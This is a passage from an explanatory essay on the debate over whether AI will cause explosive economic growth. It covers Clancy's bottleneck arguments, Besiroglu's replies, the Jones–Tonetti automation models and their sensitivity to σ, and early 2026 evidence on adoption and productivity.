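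The review's only study of modern AI was much more encouraging. Toner-Rodgers reported that teams at a materials company discovered 20–50% more new materials with an AI tool, and that these materials were more novel. Clancy suggested that this tool worked more like floodlights. But in May 2025 MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the study's data. The floodlight idea may still be right, but this study can't support it, and the review's other studies cover older and narrower tools.

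In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also warn that any stage of research can become a bottleneck. They divide research into asking questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and they think AI has helped most with design. But their formula is more optimistic than Clancy's class project. It multiplies the productivity of the four stages together, so making one stage ten times as productive makes all of science ten times as productive. They also assume that AI will struggle to match human judgment for about the next ten years, which is the point in dispute.

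### What if automation speeds itself up?

Clancy's 23-year steps also depend on a constant rate of automation. He accepts that an unusually large wave of automation would bring a burst of growth, but he expects such bursts to average out. They might not average out if better technology makes it easier to automate more tasks.

Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in their model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks in production and research, and this leads to more ideas. To set the model's numbers, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far each was automated in each decade. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, not far from the 2.3% in Clancy's example.

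Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened. But these estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the 3.6-point estimate falls to 0.1.

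They then simulate two futures, which they regard as extremes. If automation continues as it has in the private sector overall, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the updated simulations in Jones's May 2026 slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040. In the March version of this fast scenario, income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

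The slow start comes from what Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. They set σ at 0.3. At that value, if machines could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by only about 18%. In a later calculation, reported by Conversable Economist, Charles Jones has machines replace half of all inputs, and the gain is still only 19%. By the same formula, that implies a σ of about 0.2. Both figures are one-off gains that leave out any extra ideas the machines might produce.

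The results are very sensitive to σ. Automating the same third of the economy would raise GDP by 50% if σ were 0.5, but would more than triple it if σ were 0.75. Jones and Tonetti have good reasons for choosing a low value. Most studies find that capital and labour are poor substitutes, and the share of national income going to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3% as computing became cheaper and more abundant. But this evidence is about the whole economy, and the model applies the same σ to research, where it might be higher or lower.

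### Does one remaining human task prevent an explosion?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually explodes if Φ, the strength of the feedback from ideas to machines and back to ideas, is above 1. Φ is inversely proportional to β, so the feedback weakens as ideas get harder to find. In the fast scenario, Φ is about 2 even with a β of 3. With everything else unchanged, β would have to be above 6 to prevent an explosion. In the slow scenario, Φ is 0.95, just under 1, and growth very gradually approaches 19% a year.

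These figures are for a case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. By Clancy's rule, growth shouldn't accelerate in that case. The rule holds if the rate of automation is constant, but fails if automation speeds itself up. If people must instead always do at least 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. In the slow scenario, though, growth is almost the same for the next 75 years with or without this minimum.

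The argument about AI is therefore largely about which tasks people will still do, and for how long. In an essay that cites nothing later than 2022, Clancy thought AI was a long way from doing everything scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs do. He expected the last few percent of tasks to be harder and more important than people thought. In the abstract of a 2026 working paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones notes that people must still decide which hypothesis to test, and he expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He and Tonetti also expect people to keep doing some physical and personal work for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom.

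Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes that list. The blog's author expects general-purpose robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The value of σ would then matter much less, because human labour would no longer be the weak link. The author still expects other limits, such as the supply of energy. Jones and Tonetti's model has only labour and capital as inputs, so it can't show how much a shortage of energy or land would slow an economy that no longer needed human workers.

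## Why does Clancy doubt that AI will bring explosive growth?

Clancy set out his doubts in June 2023 in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Tamay Besiroglu, whose thesis on machine learning is part of Clancy's evidence that innovation gets harder. Clancy and Besiroglu call growth explosive if it is at least ten times the past century's annual rate for at least a decade. US growth has averaged about 2% a year, so they mean growth of about 20% a year. Ten years at that rate would bring as much progress as about 90 years at the usual rate.

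Clancy and Besiroglu assumed AI that can do most or all of what people do, including running companies and designing experiments. Besiroglu thought such AI was about 80% likely this century and gave a 65% chance that it would lead to explosive growth. Clancy put that chance at 10–20%, with most of it on growth near the bottom of the explosive range.

He repeated that figure in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said he expects AI to raise productivity, but that even 5% growth a year would strike him as "crazy".

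Clancy does not appear to have published a new probability since then, but he is still a sceptic. In *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026), Clancy, who took the sceptic's side in the 2023 debate, attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the median AI expert gave 25%. After they had read each other's reasoning, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed the same. In a follow-up study, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts didn't converge. Clancy thinks people mostly rely on beliefs they held before they considered AI.

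Clancy has also become less sure how long his own evidence will stay useful. In *Five Reasons to Study the Economics of Innovation* (2026), he writes that AI will probably change how people do science, and that findings from before AI "may become like economic history".

### Why Besiroglu expects an explosion

Besiroglu starts from the same growth models as Clancy. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can run two copies of everything it did before, which alone would double output. But twice as many people also have more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. For most of history, a richer economy could feed more people, who had more ideas, so growth sped up. Besiroglu thinks this loop stopped in the twentieth century because populations can grow by only a few percent a year. AI workers would restore it, as robots do in Clancy's example.

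Clancy agrees that the models imply explosive growth, but he doesn't trust them so far outside the conditions they were designed for. Economists leave out details that make little difference at 2% growth, and some of those details could be decisive at 20%. He adds that if intelligence is of limited use for predicting far into an unfamiliar future, having much more of it may also achieve less than people expect. This last argument is weak, since forecasting is hard partly because forecasters can't rerun events, whereas inventors can test a design and try again.

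### More machines on the tasks they can already do

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Clancy described three ways AI could make growth explode. One is to put a huge number of digital workers on the tasks machines can do, which might reduce the amount of other work people need to do. For example, perhaps a thousand times as much theorising would let scientists run a tenth as many experiments.

Clancy thinks the history of computing is already a test of whether AI will bring explosive growth. Computers became vastly more powerful, but economic growth stayed steady. He concludes that doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another.

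Besiroglu replies that a poor replacement can still be good enough if it is plentiful. If AI did 75% of all tasks, he estimates that ten times as many digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human labour. Whether he is right depends on σ, which measures how well one task can replace another. With a σ of 0.5, ten times as much work on 75% of tasks would roughly triple output. With the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, output would less than double however many digital workers there were, rising by at most about 81%.

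The history of computing supports a low σ, so Clancy has the stronger argument here. But computers did a narrow range of tasks extremely well, and their history is much weaker evidence about machines that can do most tasks.

### A jump in the share of tasks machines can do

AI could also take over many new tasks in a short time. If it took over 90% of what people do, ten times as many people would be free to work on each remaining task. Besiroglu relies mainly on this possibility. Past machines each automated a small part of production, and firms had to reorganise around them at great expense. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and developers can improve it by buying more computing power. He expected enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks to become available at most a few decades after there was enough to automate 20%.

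The speed of automation matters more here than σ does. Suppose σ is 0.3, machines do unlimited amounts of 75% of the tasks, and everyone who used to do those tasks moves to the rest. Output rises about sevenfold. Spread over ten years, that is about 22% a year, which is explosive. Over 30 years it is about 7% a year, and over a century about 2%. These figures leave out new ideas and shortages of land, energy or materials. Besiroglu says that Clancy's argument depends on automation taking about a century.

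Clancy gives two reasons to expect a slow change. Workers would need retraining, especially if a scientist had to become an entrepreneur. More importantly, he expects "a billion little bottlenecks", each of which matters in some industries:

- Crops take time to grow, and diseases take time to respond to a drug.
- Robots may lag behind software, and some materials may be scarce.
- Many jobs leave no written record to train on, so a machine might have to learn them at the pace of an apprentice. Workers who fear for their jobs may refuse to share what they know.
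- New drugs need clinical trials, new buildings need planning permission, and lawyers, doctors and plumbers need licences.
- Rivals in advertising, politics or patent disputes may use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts.

Industries without such obstacles may progress very fast, but their products would become cheap. Unless people bought far more of those products, the industries would then make up only a small part of the economy.

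Besiroglu answers several of these points. Engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Better experiments would teach more, and simulations could replace some of them. A scarce material would hold back growth only if it was vital, had no substitute even with advanced technology, and was impossible to produce in much larger amounts. He is less sure about regulation, but he expects the money at stake to put governments under great pressure to change the rules.

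Clancy calls these replies speculative. He says some path through the unknowns leads to explosive growth, but he suspects "that's not where most paths lead". This understates the chance of explosive growth, because the unknowns are not independent. AI good enough to simulate a drug trial would probably also be good at designing experiments and finding substitutes for rare metals. His reply on incentives is stronger. As a funder of science policy, he has found it hard to get people to fix even important problems, and many problems remain unsolved even though solving them would pay well.

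Other economists have since made similar arguments. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey expects AI's potential to remain limited until regulators, insurers, courts and professions adapt, which takes much longer than releasing a new model. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by Nathan Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek of the Economic Innovation Group (February 2026), warns that millions of AI "geniuses" might not bring a productivity boom. It starts from the finding by Fort, Goldschlag and others that ideas are not getting harder to find. It suggests that growth has slowed because ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower growth in the labour supply has meant fewer start-ups, and large firms use political connections to hold off rivals.

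These are only possible causes, since Fort and her co-authors did not test them. But the essay does support Clancy's case that AI will run into bottlenecks. It does so while disputing his view that innovation gets harder, so his case doesn't depend on that view.

### Machines that do everything

Clancy accepts that growth could explode if machines did every task, and he finds it plausible that they will eventually do nearly all of them.

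But if that takes a long time, people will already be rich when it happens, and they may want things machines can't supply. Taylor Swift's fans can stream all her songs, yet they pay a lot to see her in person. If people spend most of their income on human performers, teachers and companions, producing everything else faster won't add much to GDP.

Besiroglu doesn't answer this point directly, but he doubts there will be a "convenient gap" for people once AI can do almost everything else. He also argues that the growth held back by bottlenecks will come all at once when machines take over the last tasks.

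Clancy's argument is about GDP more than technology. An economy could grow at only 4% because its citizens spend their money on concerts, even while its machines cure diseases and build power plants faster than ever. That would not count as explosive growth under the debate's definition, but it could change the world just as much.

### Two arguments from history

Clancy asks what would happen if 100 billion digital scientists handed over the blueprints for the next 50 years of technology. He thinks many countries are already in this position, because the technology they use is about 50 years behind that of the United States. They can buy advanced chips without building the factories, skip landlines and go straight to mobile phones, and borrow money from abroad. Even so, the most successful of them grew by about 10% a year. Countries that reached 20% were almost always small ones that had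 found natural resources.

This is one of his best arguments because it separates using ideas from discovering them. His focus on the most successful countries also partly answers the objection that most poor countries are badly governed. But those countries had blueprints without a new supply of workers. The AI in the debate would also supply the engineers and managers who put the blueprints to use, and catching up was slow partly because such people were scarce.

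Clancy's argument is also only against growth of 20% a year or more, so he could be right even if growth becomes faster than any rich country has seen. He concedes that 10% growth, which doubles incomes about every seven years, has a precedent. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the AI company Anthropic published scenarios in 2026 with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. Anthropic calls the fastest scenario, which comes with 12% unemployment, "extreme", but its growth rate is still below 20%.

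Clancy also doubts, on historical grounds, that the Industrial Revolution proves growth can jump tenfold. Average growth did rise from perhaps 0.1% a year to about 1.6%. But when Clancy checked estimates for 1200 to 1600, he found growth above 1.6% about a third of the time, including some stretches of around 30 years that averaged industrial-era rates. In each case, later setbacks wiped out the gains. On this reading, the Industrial Revolution sustained a growth rate that economies had already reached at times, whereas modern economies don't grow by 20% in some years and shrink in others, so AI has no comparable rate to sustain.

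Single years of fast growth are poor evidence, since a good harvest after a bad one could produce them without any new technology. The 30-year stretches are better evidence, though Besiroglu warns that historical economic data can be unreliable. The Industrial Revolution made the best medieval growth rates permanent. If AI did the same for today's best rates, growth would stay at the 10% a year seen in East Asia, which is half of what Besiroglu predicts and five times the usual US rate.

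### The signs Clancy said to watch for

In 2024 Clancy named two developments that would make him take explosive growth more seriously. The more important was fast adoption of AI across many industries, because that would suggest the bottlenecks he describes exist but don't matter much. The other was shrinking research teams, as scientists give AI the work they now give to co-authors.

The number of AI users is growing fast, but firms seem slow to change how they work. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) reports that the use of AI models has grown almost exponentially for more than a decade in nearly all sciences. Companies face obstacles much like those Clancy described. At a Harvard event in September 2026, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said that the range of tasks models can complete on their own doubles every four to seven months.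 But large firms keep their data behind internal barriers, and AI may make little difference until they pay to reorganise it. Zhao Ying reports in Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, that total factor productivity had not clearly risen.

McCrory estimated that current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth if the gains spread through the economy over the next decade. That would be a large effect, but much closer to Clancy's forecast of somewhat faster growth than to Besiroglu's.

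The evidence on team sizes is mostly anecdotal, such as the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026). Author counts may also be a poor measure of team size, because AI often replaces research assistants, whom many papers don't list as authors. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes scientists who leave literature searches, database queries and data analysis to AI agents, then check the results in the morning. Checking has become the bottleneck. A lone scientist with many agents would count as a smaller team, but the research would go only as fast as that person could check it.

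### Computer-based research moves faster than medicine

Clancy's older remark that AI was a long way from doing everything scientists do now looks much less accurate for research that needs only a computer. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper without human help. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of a 2025 machine learning conference.

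Most of the bottlenecks Clancy describes don't apply to this kind of research or to mathematics. A computer experiment or a proof needs no patients, rare metals or planning permission, and a computer can often check the result. So success in these fields is weak evidence of how fast the rest of the economy can change.

Medicine has clear bottlenecks. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, notes that there are about 10^60 possible druglike molecules, and AI is best at searching such enormous sets. But the economist Luis Garicano told Yascha Mounk that people can invent as many cancer compounds as they like and still face years of clinical trials.

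A delay of this kind doesn't have to limit growth permanently. If AI found ten times as many good drugs and companies tested them all at once, as Besiroglu suggests, patients would wait just as long for the first ones and then get ten times as many each year. But that would take ten times as many trial patients, doctors and hospital beds, and researchers who need one trial's results to design the next would still have to wait.

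AI has not yet clearly raised productivity across the whole economy. According to Zhao, the economist Jason Furman said at the Harvard event that the tasks machines can't yet do may prevent an unlimited explosion in output, but that McCrory's extra 1.8 points a year would be enough to make officials rethink their economic forecasts. The weak productivity figures fit Clancy's account of bottlenecks, but they don't refute Besiroglu's prediction, which was about what would happen once AI could do nearly all human work.
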